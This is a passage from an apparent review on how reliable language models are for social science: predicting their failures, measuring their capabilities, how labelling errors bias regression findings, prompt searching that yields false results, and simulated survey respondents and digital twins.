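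The scales can also help explain a failure. Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. In a simplified example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. One should expect the model to fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2.

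The AUROC, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones, was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks. It fell to 0.81 when the researchers left whole tasks out of the training data, and to 0.75 when they left out whole benchmarks. The predicted probabilities were well calibrated, with average errors of about 1, 2 and 4 percentage points in these three tests.

The researchers compared the random forest with an assessor built by fine-tuning a Llama model on the text of the questions. The Llama assessor did equally well on familiar tasks (0.84) but worse on new ones (0.79). It took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the random forest took 4 seconds on a laptop chip, not counting the time GPT-4o needed to rate the questions.

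### What share of the answers could a researcher trust?

PredictaBoard, the benchmark by Pacchiardi and colleagues, measures more directly how many texts still need reading, which a researcher can't work out from an AUROC. It scores a language model as a pair with an assessor, which can't see the model's answer. The benchmark uses the results of 41 language models on 11,383 exam-style questions, and it also tests whether the assessors still work on 5,761 questions from a different benchmark.

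One of its measures is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability a(xᵢ) and the result vᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

BS = (1/n) Σ (a(xᵢ) − vᵢ)².

In the paper's illustration, system A is right 66% of the time and its assessor has a Brier score of 0.132 (lower is better). System B is right 50% of the time, but its assessor scores 0.029. A user who can send the doubtful questions elsewhere may prefer system B, because its failures are easier to avoid.

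PredictaBoard's main measure starts with the user's tolerance for error, such as 5%. The assessor rejects the riskiest questions until the error rate among the rest is below that limit. The share of questions that remains is the "predictably valid region". A model that always fails scores zero, even though its failures are perfectly predictable, because the assessor has to reject every question.

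One can work out roughly what Zhou and colleagues' results would mean on this measure. Suppose a model labels 90% of a researcher's texts correctly, and the assessor's risk scores for right and wrong labels follow two bell curves of equal width. The AUROC then determines the distance between the curves:

| Questions the assessor faces | AUROC | Errors among the riskiest 20% of texts | Texts kept at 5% error | Texts kept at 1% error |
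|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 65% | 84% | 28% |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 59% | 79% | 18% |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 50% | 66% | 4% |

With 1,000 errors in 10,000 texts, a researcher who read the 2,000 texts that even the weakest of these assessors ranked as riskiest would find about 500 errors, compared with about 200 in 2,000 random texts. An assessor could therefore save a lot of work for a researcher who accepts an error rate of 5%. To reach 1%, the researcher would have to read nearly everything, unless the assessor had been trained on very similar texts.

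### Are failures unpredictable after all?

Zhou and colleagues' results show that at least some failures follow a pattern that can be used to predict them. A simple program using 19 numbers per question predicts failures much better than chance, which suggests that people's poor predictions are partly due to their own limitations. But the program falls well short of identifying every failure.

Some of the remaining failures may be impossible to predict, because a model can answer a question correctly in one run and fail on it in the next. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of a test and a 50% chance in the other half. An assessor that knew these probabilities exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.74. An AUROC below 1 can therefore reflect chance in the model's answers as well as a weakness in the assessor.

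The strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1 from 2024, got 84% of the questions right, and Zhou and colleagues say they had too few very hard questions to challenge the best models. The AUROC on new benchmarks fell most for models that reason before answering, by 0.05 to 0.11. Most leading models now reason, so the average of 0.75 may be too optimistic for them, although harder questions might make their failures easier to predict. The method should be tested on current models before anyone relies on these figures.

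Assessors also need many scored answers. Each assessor in the main test learned from about 14,500 questions with known answers, and a new version of the language model requires a new set of results. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention assessors that pool results from many language models, so that each new model has to answer fewer questions. Developers can score answers easily because benchmarks come with answer keys. A political scientist with 10,000 unlabelled speeches has no key. An assessor trained on benchmarks would face the situation in the last row of the table, or a harder one, because labelling speeches with a codebook differs more from exam questions than one exam does from another. The researcher would have to label some speeches by hand to find out whether the assessor works on them.

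Describing a question's demands also doesn't capture a model's habits. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore adds propensities to the assessor, such as whether a model tends to answer when the text doesn't contain the answer, and tests this on six datasets, holding out one at a time. Such habits matter when a codebook includes the category "unclear", because a model that nearly always picks a definite label will make predictable errors on ambiguous texts, however capable it is.

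### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

All these predictors depend on accurate measurements of success and failure, which are becoming harder to make for the strongest models. In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of software tasks that take a person about 12 hours. But Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks, and that few of them were long enough to show where it would start to fail.

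The human times are uncertain too. METR pays software engineers to attempt the tasks, but for 29% of the tasks it had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's value instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published in November, found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between engineers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so METR's data are much more reliable for measuring how fast models improve than for measuring what a particular model can do.

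High reliability is harder still to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a horizon at 99% success would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that reliable human times for such tasks are hard to get. A model with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049), so even a perfect score on 300 tasks would barely rule that rate out.

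METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark-based horizons were estimated from a general index of model capability, not measured directly on METR's tasks, and the companies may define a task differently. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a forecast for one's own project.

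On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed tests of AI systems. METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

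No program can check such answers, so METR has to rely on expert judgement, which is slow and open to dispute. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Many of the things social scientists ask models to label, such as the tone of a speech or the strength of an argument, have no automatic check either. Before researchers can say how often a model mislabels them, several careful readers need to agree on the right label.

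## Audits of model-made labels: how errors alter findings

Many published datasets include labels from trained readers, so researchers can audit a model by having it label the same texts. They can count how often the model is right or, in a more demanding audit, repeat a study's analysis with the model's labels and check whether the finding changes.

Simple audits have often favoured the models. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, compared ChatGPT with workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. On 6,183 tweets and news articles, ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate at tasks such as judging relevance, stance and topic. Each ChatGPT label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the MTurk price.

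Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026), in *GPT as a measurement tool*, tested newer GPT models on more than 1,000 tasks that people had already labelled. They found that the models were "generally indistinguishable from human evaluators" and that the labels didn't depend on the exact prompting strategy. They estimate that rating 100,000 sermons on ten attributes costs between $43 and $1,083, depending on the model, and about $700,000 with people paid $15 an hour. Asirvatham works at OpenAI and Mokski did the research there, so the company had an interest in the result, but a result from so many tasks is unlikely to depend on a few lucky examples.

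These results are good reasons to prefer a model to hurried crowd workers, but they don't show that a finding based on the model's labels is correct.

### Why accuracy does not protect a finding

Researchers usually label texts to study a relation, such as whether one newspaper reports more legal trouble than another. Let V be the right label, V̂ the model's label and Δ = V̂ − V its error. If the researcher regresses the label on a single explanatory variable W, the coefficient is

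β = Cov(W, V̂) / Var(W) = Cov(W, V) / Var(W) + Cov(W, Δ) / Var(W) = β\* + λ.

Here β\* is the coefficient that the correct labels would give, and λ is the coefficient from regressing the model's errors on W. The bias is therefore λ, regardless of the model's accuracy. Ludwig and colleagues prove this for any number of explanatory variables and note that econometricians have known it for decades.

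Suppose a researcher uses a model to label 5,000 reports from each of two newspapers, A and B, and 30% of each paper's reports mention a legal risk. The model misses 10% of the true cases in both papers. It wrongly flags 5% of the other reports in A and 15% in B, perhaps because B's writers use more courtroom metaphors.

| | Newspaper A | Newspaper B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 30% | 30% |
| Correctly flagged (0.9 × 30%) | 27% | 27% |
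| Wrongly flagged (5% or 15% of the other 70%) | 3.5% | 10.5% |
| Rate the model reports | 30.5% | 37.5% |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 86.5% |

The model is 90% accurate overall, but its labels show a gap of 7 percentage points between A and B that doesn't exist. The gap equals λ because the model overstates the rate by 0.5 points in A and 7.5 points in B. With 10,000 reports, the gap is more than seven times its standard error, so it would pass any ordinary significance test. Labelling more reports would make the false finding look more certain.

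If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the other reports in both papers, it would still have been 90% accurate, but its labels would have given 34% for each paper, with no gap. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough to distinguish the two cases.

Evenly spread errors make real differences look smaller. If a model mislabels 10% of positive cases and 10% of negative cases, a true rate p is measured as 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, so a real gap of 10 points shrinks to 8. Statisticians call this attenuation, and it makes weak effects easier to miss.

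In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared the two kinds of error in a simulation. The simulation had 10,000 patients, about half of whom took a new antibiotic, and three annotators who read the patients' notes for side effects. The drug's true effect was a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a random 15% of labels wrong | 85.0% | 0.62 |
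| Misses 25% of side effects with the new drug, 1% without it | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects with the new drug, 30% without it | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator's labels gave the estimate closest to the true value, but by a small margin. Yang and Wang chose the error rates as an illustration, so the simulation can't show how often real models err this unevenly. To find out, researchers have to use labels from real models in actual regressions.

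### Headlines and Congressional bills

Ludwig and colleagues kept the data and the regression fixed and changed only the model and the prompt. In one audit, five OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5-mini, judged whether financial headlines from 2019 were good, bad or neutral news for the company. Each model received nine prompts. Two differed only in the format of the answer, four gave the model a persona such as a finance expert, and three told it to think carefully or to explain its reasoning. The researchers then regressed the companies' share returns on the labels.

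The table gives the range of coefficients, in percentage points of return, after dropping the most extreme 5% at each end.

| | Return after 1 day | After 5 days | After 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | −2.48 to 0.08 | −1.79 to 0.47 | −1.58 to 1.19 |
| Bad news | 0.09 to 3.47 | −0.20 to 2.33 | −0.13 to 2.51 |

Five of the six ranges include both positive and negative values. Depending on the prompt, a researcher could have reported that good news raises or lowers the share price over ten days.

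This audit probably exaggerates the problem. The regressions also included the model's rating of how big the news was and let the effect of a label depend on that rating, so the coefficients don't give the average effect of a good or bad headline. This may explain why the typical one-day coefficient is negative for good news and positive for bad news. The label is also the explanatory variable here, so its errors rescale the true coefficient and add a further bias if the labels are related to other influences on returns. Nobody had labelled the headlines by hand, so the audit can't show which estimates were closest to the truth.

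The other audit used 10,000 Congressional bills. Four models labelled each bill's policy topic, and the researchers regressed the topic on the sponsor's party, the sponsor's ideological score and whether the bill began in the Senate. The estimates varied a lot in size but mostly kept the same sign. Depending on the model and prompt, Democratic sponsorship raised the chance that a bill was about health by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Of the 15 relations that Ludwig and colleagues tabulate, only the one between Democratic sponsorship and bills about government operations had estimates of both signs, ranging from −1.4 to +0.3 points. The headline results therefore support their general warning that estimates change sign much better than the bill results do.

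Trained people had already labelled these bills, so Ludwig and colleagues could also count how often the models' labels gave misleading results. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills at random, computed a 95% confidence interval from the model's labels, and checked whether it contained the coefficient estimated from the human labels for all 10,000 bills. The interval should contain that coefficient about 95% of the time.

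| Model | Typical regression (median) | Bad case (5th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 64% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 59% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% | 39% |

With GPT-4o, the typical regression was nearly sound, but in one in twenty regressions the interval missed the right answer at least a third of the time. A researcher without any human labels couldn't have known which kind they had.

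### Two published studies, eight models

Yang and Wang reran two published studies with labels from eight models. The first was a randomised trial of a reading programme with 5,494 American first- and second-graders. When human graders scored the essays, the programme's effect on social studies writing was 0.44. The benefit was still significant with each model's labels, but the estimates were smaller, ranging from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B.

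All eight models gave effects smaller than the original, so averaging them wouldn't have recovered it. Choosing the model that agreed best with the human graders wouldn't have either. Scores from gpt-oss-120B had the highest correlation with the human scores, at 0.73, but gave a rather modest effect, while Gemma-3-27B, with a correlation of 0.65, came closest to the original result. Some of the shortfall may be attenuation. If the effect is in standard deviations and a model's scores are the human scores plus random noise, a correlation of 0.73 would shrink the original effect of 0.44 to 0.32.

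The second study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. The original analysis, which used labels from crowd workers, found that it does, by about 24 percentage points. Labels from two of the models Yang and Wang tried, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, led to the same conclusion, but labels from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B led to the opposite one.

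The reversal shows that a researcher who had tried only one model could have published either conclusion, depending on the model, without seeing any sign of trouble. It doesn't prove that those two models were wrong. Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-120B disagreed on half of the news fragments, which suggests that the question was unclear, and crowd workers aren't a very reliable standard.

Trying several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that three models were all biased towards neutrality when labelling tweets about abortion, under all four kinds of prompt. A researcher who checked one of these models against the others would have taken their agreement as reassurance. The test covered only 280 tweets on one topic and no large commercial models, so it's weak evidence about how common such shared errors are.

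### Wrong conclusions across 2,361 hypotheses

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest audit, *Large Language Model Hacking*. They use "hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion because of how one set up the model, by accident or on purpose. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets and had 18 models label the texts with at least five prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that UK Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis they ran one regression with human labels and one with each set of model labels, and compared the results at the usual 5% significance level.

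They counted a false positive when only the model's labels gave a significant result, a missed effect when only the human labels did, and a reversed effect when both did but with opposite signs. The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect:

Risk = (false positives + missed effects + reversed effects) / 2.

| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Risk |
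|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

GPT-4o missed far fewer real effects than the tiny Llama model, but it produced just as many false positives. When it found a real effect in the right direction, its estimate of the effect's size was off by 41% on average.

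The 31% risk depends on the mix of hypotheses and treats the results from human labels as the truth, so it isn't the share of published findings based on model labels that are false. If the human labels gave p = 0.051 and the model's gave p = 0.049, Baumann and colleagues counted a false positive, although the two results are practically the same. The false positive rate approached 70% when the human result was just short of significance. But errors remained common far from the threshold, and the estimates changed little when the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the human results. They also dropped texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so another researcher's texts may well be harder to label.

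The risk varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on political ideology or the framing of an issue. More accurate labels usually meant a lower risk, but on one task the risk was 50% even with an F1 of 0.93. F1, the study's measure of accuracy, is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. The risk was no lower on tasks where people agreed more.

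Larger models had lower risks, but the benefit shrank as size increased. The Llama models' risk fell from 50% at 1 billion parameters to 37% at 8 billion, then only to 32% at 70 billion. Adding worked examples or more detail to the prompt made almost no difference once the researchers had accounted for accuracy, though all the factors they considered explained only 15% of the variation in errors. Choosing the model that did best on a hand-labelled sample lowered the risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

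Reading more texts by hand helped most. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the risk was about 20%. Even 100 human labels held false positives to around 10%, although a sample that small misses many real effects. Statistical corrections that combine human and model labels also reduced false positives, but missed more real effects.

### Searching for the wanted answer

A researcher who picks one sensible model and prompt and accepts the result runs the average risk. Someone who wants a particular result can keep changing the model and prompt until it appears. Baumann and colleagues measured how often this would work with the set-ups they had tried:

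- Where the human labels showed no significant effect, at least one set-up produced one in 94.4% of cases.
- Where there was a significant effect, at least one set-up hid it in 98.1% of cases and at least one reversed it in 68.3%.

These figures include very small models, whose use a reviewer might question. With only the seven best models, a search could still produce a false effect in 69.7% of cases and hide a real one in 68.1%.

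Much of this follows from the number of attempts. Combining 18 models with five prompts gives 90 set-ups. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would produce one 99% of the time (1 − 0.95⁹⁰ = 0.99). Real set-ups label the same texts and so aren't independent, but the problem is the same as in p-hacking, where a researcher tries different analyses until one is significant. A researcher could abuse human coding in the same way, by rewriting the instructions and hiring new coders, but each attempt would take weeks and cost a lot. Trying a new prompt takes minutes, and readers of the finished paper see only the one that worked.

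Asirvatham and colleagues found that prompts hardly matter, but they used only GPT models and mostly tested whether the labels stayed the same. A finding can change even when few labels do, so their result is compatible with searching working so well. Suppose two prompts disagree on 3% of texts. If those texts all belong to one of two equally large groups and their labels change in the same direction, the gap between the groups moves by 6 percentage points.

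Most prompt searching probably isn't fraud. A researcher tries a prompt, gets a result that contradicts the theory, decides the model misunderstood the codebook, and rewrites the instructions. The second result looks right, so the researcher stops rewriting. Each step is defensible, but the researcher would have kept the first prompt if it had supported the theory. Choosing a prompt because its labels match a hand-labelled sample is legitimate, since the choice doesn't depend on the finding. It also helps to preregister the model and prompts and report the results from all of them, as Baumann and colleagues recommend.

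### Do newer models lower these rates?

The audits that count wrong conclusions include few recent models, and the results for those models are mixed. GPT-5-nano did worse on the bills than GPT-3.5-Turbo, and GPT-5-mini did about as well as the older GPT-4o, but the two newer models are small, cheap versions of GPT-5. In the study by Baumann and colleagues, Qwen3-32B had a slightly higher risk of a wrong conclusion than its predecessor of the same size (35% against 32%).

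Better evidence on accuracy comes from *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026), which tested the leading models of 2026 on the same 18 tasks that other researchers had given GPT-4 in 2023. The scores are F1 averaged over the categories and multiplied by 100.

| Task | Random guessing | GPT-4 (2023) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Best 2026 model |
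|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative language | 25.0 | 17.5 | 91.5 | 92.5 |
| Misinformation | 50.0 | 26.9 | 82.3 | 83.9 |
| Political ideology of a statement | 33.3 | 60.0 | 61.2 | 65.3 |
| Stance | 33.3 | 76.0 | 68.8 | 75.8 |
| Empathy | 33.3 | 6.4 | 29.9 | 31.4 |

Some of the gains are very large, though GPT-4 sometimes scored below random guessing, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Three years of progress made little or no difference on ideology and stance, which political scientists often want to measure.

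On empathy, every 2026 model scored below random guessing. A small older model trained on labelled examples had scored 71.6, so the texts do contain the necessary information. The leading models may apply a different definition of empathy from the original annotators', which better reasoning wouldn't fix. The errors also occurred at high confidence. Jev, a 2026 model built to choose among fixed labels and state a probability for each, was right on only 38% of the empathy texts about which it was at least 90% confident.

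Newer models therefore probably lead to fewer wrong conclusions on many tasks, but that can't be assumed for any particular task. Even a more accurate model can produce a false finding in a large collection. If a better model halved every error rate in the newspaper example, it would be 95% accurate and the false gap would shrink from 7 points to 3.5. With 10,000 reports, that is still almost four times the standard error. Because newer models make labels cheaper, the researcher might label 40,000 reports, which would make the smaller false gap look as certain as the original one.

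## Models as simulated respondents and as forecasters

When a model mislabels a text, someone can read the text and correct the label, but a simulated survey answer has no text to check it against. Researchers can find errors only by asking real people the same question, which is the expense they hoped to avoid. Simulating respondents is still rare in leading journals. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched 2,143 papers from eight journals and found 27 that used language models for measurement, of which only two simulated survey participants.

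### How a persona prompt works

Researchers usually begin by describing a person to the model. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) wrote a short first-person backstory for each participant in several American surveys. One narrator is a young, white, upper-class man who is conservative and a strong Republican. His backstory ends as he is about to list four words describing supporters of the Democratic Party, and GPT-3 supplied "liberal", "socialist", "communist" and "atheist". When the narrator was a poor, elderly woman and a strong Democrat, it supplied "liberal", "young", "female" and "poor".

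Argyle and colleagues call a set of such answers a silicon sample. If B is a backstory and V is a vote, the share of people who vote a certain way is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B).

GPT-3 was trained on text from the internet, where some kinds of people write far more than others, so its distribution of backstories, P(B), doesn't match the country's. Taking the backstories from a nationally representative survey corrects P(B), but the method also depends on P(V | B), the model's estimate of how a person with a given backstory votes, which the survey doesn't correct.

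Argyle and colleagues had 2,873 people judge lists of four words without knowing who had written them. The judges thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. This shows that GPT-3's lists were plausible, but not that they matched what particular groups wrote. However, the silicon samples also resembled the human data in how demographics, attitudes and reported behaviour were related. The researchers concluded that silicon samples could be used to explore hypotheses about US politics before paying for human participants.

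### Averages, effects and spread

In 2024 Bisbee and colleagues reported that simulated answers vary less than real ones. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) lists this among the field's consistent findings, along with models' tendency to flatten or caricature groups.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model correctly described a 70/30 split between two answers but, when asked for one answer at a time, gave the more common one in all 200 calls. This is the best strategy for guessing individual answers, because it is right 70% of the time, while picking each answer as often as people do is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A simulation can therefore score well on individual answers and still be useless for studying disagreement.

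Models also poorly reproduce the relations between people's answers to different questions. The paper on latent predispositions cites work in which neither persona prompts nor further training reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey, and other work in which models answered too consistently. A political scientist who studied such a sample might overestimate how consistent most people's political views are.

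Simulations do better at predicting the average effect of an experiment. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans in 70 survey experiments and compared the average answers across conditions. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85. The later version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, reports that correlations stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so memorization can't explain the whole result.

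However, GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects. A correlation doesn't show this, since it would still be 1 if every prediction were twice the true effect. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that correlations were low for field experiments and for differences in effect between demographic groups. Cui, Li and Zhou found a similar weakness when they used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. *The AI interviewer* reports that they recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor's effect depends on another.

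Some commercial results are better. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method that PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive. The model writes a free-text reaction to a product, and software converts the reaction to a rating by comparing it with reference statements. Across 57 surveys on personal-care products, the method ranked products by people's intention to buy about 90% as reliably as people repeat their own ratings. Its ratings also had a realistic spread, perhaps because the model never had to pick a number.

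Newer models haven't closed the gap in general. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and found that the model's samples still diverged meaningfully from human ones.

### A game the models hadn't memorised

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple game that is less famous than most. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 extra. If you expect the other player to ask for 20, your best choice is 19, which would earn you 39. If you expect 19, your best choice is 18, and so on. People typically choose 17, three steps down from 20.

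The researchers ran eight models 1,000 times each. The more advanced ones mostly chose 20 or 19, except GPT-3.5, whose answers varied more than people's. All eight distributions differed significantly from that of the 108 people in the original experiment. The answers also changed when the researchers translated the prompt or told the model to play as a human or a rational player.

The models could recite the instructions of classic games that test the same kind of reasoning, but not the instructions of the game Gao and colleagues used. Other researchers had found that models reasoned at least as deeply as people in one of the classic games, and Gao and colleagues suspect that memory contributed to that success. In their own experiment, only a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on human answers to the game reproduced the human distribution, and they think it merely copied its training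 data.

All of these models date from early 2024 or before. Current models surely reason better, but they may not be better simulated respondents, because a simulated respondent should reason only as far as ordinary people do.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to solve the problem by training a model, Centaur, on human behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, they turned 160 psychology experiments into text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices.

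The researchers kept back 10% of the participants for testing. For each choice, they recorded the negative logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to the person's actual choice, so lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. This means Centaur typically assigned the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% to 57% for the others. It also beat Llama on experiments with new cover stories, an extra option or an entirely new subject (logical reasoning).

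Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses between two options 100 times. One option pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap halfway through. If a player switches once, soon after the swap, the rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a simulated player following that rule would never switch.

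Centaur had a milder form of this problem. When it played on its own, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. It also made many more errors than people do on a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data. In another game, people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur earned about as much as people in this game and explored to a similar degree, but Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't explore more when it had more choices left. The two teams measured different things, so their disagreement is unresolved.

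In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions in four experiments with an instruction to press J every time. Centaur's predictions largely did not follow this instruction, and they still matched people's choices better than the specialised models' predictions did. On two of the four tasks, this was true even when Centaur was given only the list of earlier choices. Patterns in a person's earlier choices, such as a habit of alternating, evidently help a lot in predicting the next one.

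This doesn't refute Centaur, which predicted best with the original text. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* also notes that Liu and Ding didn't address Centaur's success in new scenarios. But many experiments change only one sentence in the instructions, and a model that relies on earlier choices could miss the effect of that change.

A safer use of Centaur is to generate ideas that are then tested on people. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories from experiments on simulated participants, and the researchers tested these theories on ten human experiments. According to the paper's full title, such theories can generalise to humans.

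### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulated respondent that imitates one real person, using that person's earlier answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes early twins, built from interviews and surveys, that reproduced people's survey answers 86% as often as the people themselves did when asked again. Other early twins reached 88% on the same kind of measure. They were built from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset with over 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans.

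Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited people from that dataset to take part in 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, and gave their twins the same questions. For each answer they computed

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale.

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. The researchers also measured the correlation across people, which shows whether the twins rank people in the right order.

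| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers without a model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (same prompt for everyone) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The twins' accuracy of 75% is only slightly better than the 73% achieved by a model that knows nothing about the person, and random answers get 63%. The 500 answers added almost nothing to the accuracy beyond the demographic facts. They improved the correlation, but only to 0.20, which means that the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between people.

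The twins' average answer to a question typically missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. A survey of eight to ten randomly chosen people would come about as close. Simulating thousands more twins would only make the wrong answer look more certain, as with mislabelled texts.

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so a researcher who relied on them would misrepresent some groups more than others. On questions with right answers, they tended to answer perfectly, unlike the people they simulated.

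The twins responded differently in new experiments than in famous ones. People tend to stay with a preselected option, and the twins showed this effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new version of it. Peng and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included the classic result. If so, a researcher who tests a simulation on well-known findings before using it on a new question will overestimate its accuracy.

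Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, but GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur did no better overall. Part of the difficulty is in the data, since even a conventional statistical model trained on 650 real answers to the same question had a correlation below 0.29. The twins fell far short of copying a person, but without seeing any answers to the question, they ranked people about as well as that model did after training on 180.

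### Questions that nobody had answered yet

The strongest test so far comes from *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, November 2026), which used a yearly survey of residents in and around Baltimore. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the profile and 258 earlier answers of each of 1,271 people from the 2025 survey, and had it answer 22 new questions from the 2026 survey as each person would. They registered the predictions before anyone had answered those questions, so the model couldn't have memorised the results.

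The researchers compared rankings to find out whether a simulation could help choose which questions to include. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They also split the 1,161 human respondents from 2026 into random halves and checked how well the two halves' rankings matched.

| Questions ranked by | Simulation and people | Two halves of the people |
|---|---|---|
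| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Spread of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Gap between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gap between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Gap between full-time workers and unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

These results are good for three of the four group comparisons, and better than the earlier literature would suggest. The poor result on ideology is partly due to the survey, because conservatives and liberals hardly differed on these local questions and even the two halves of the human sample agreed poorly. The simulated answers also varied too little, which is due to the model. Their average variance was 0.06, compared with 0.10 among people. The sample size needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so a researcher who planned a survey from the simulated figures would recruit about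 40% too few people.

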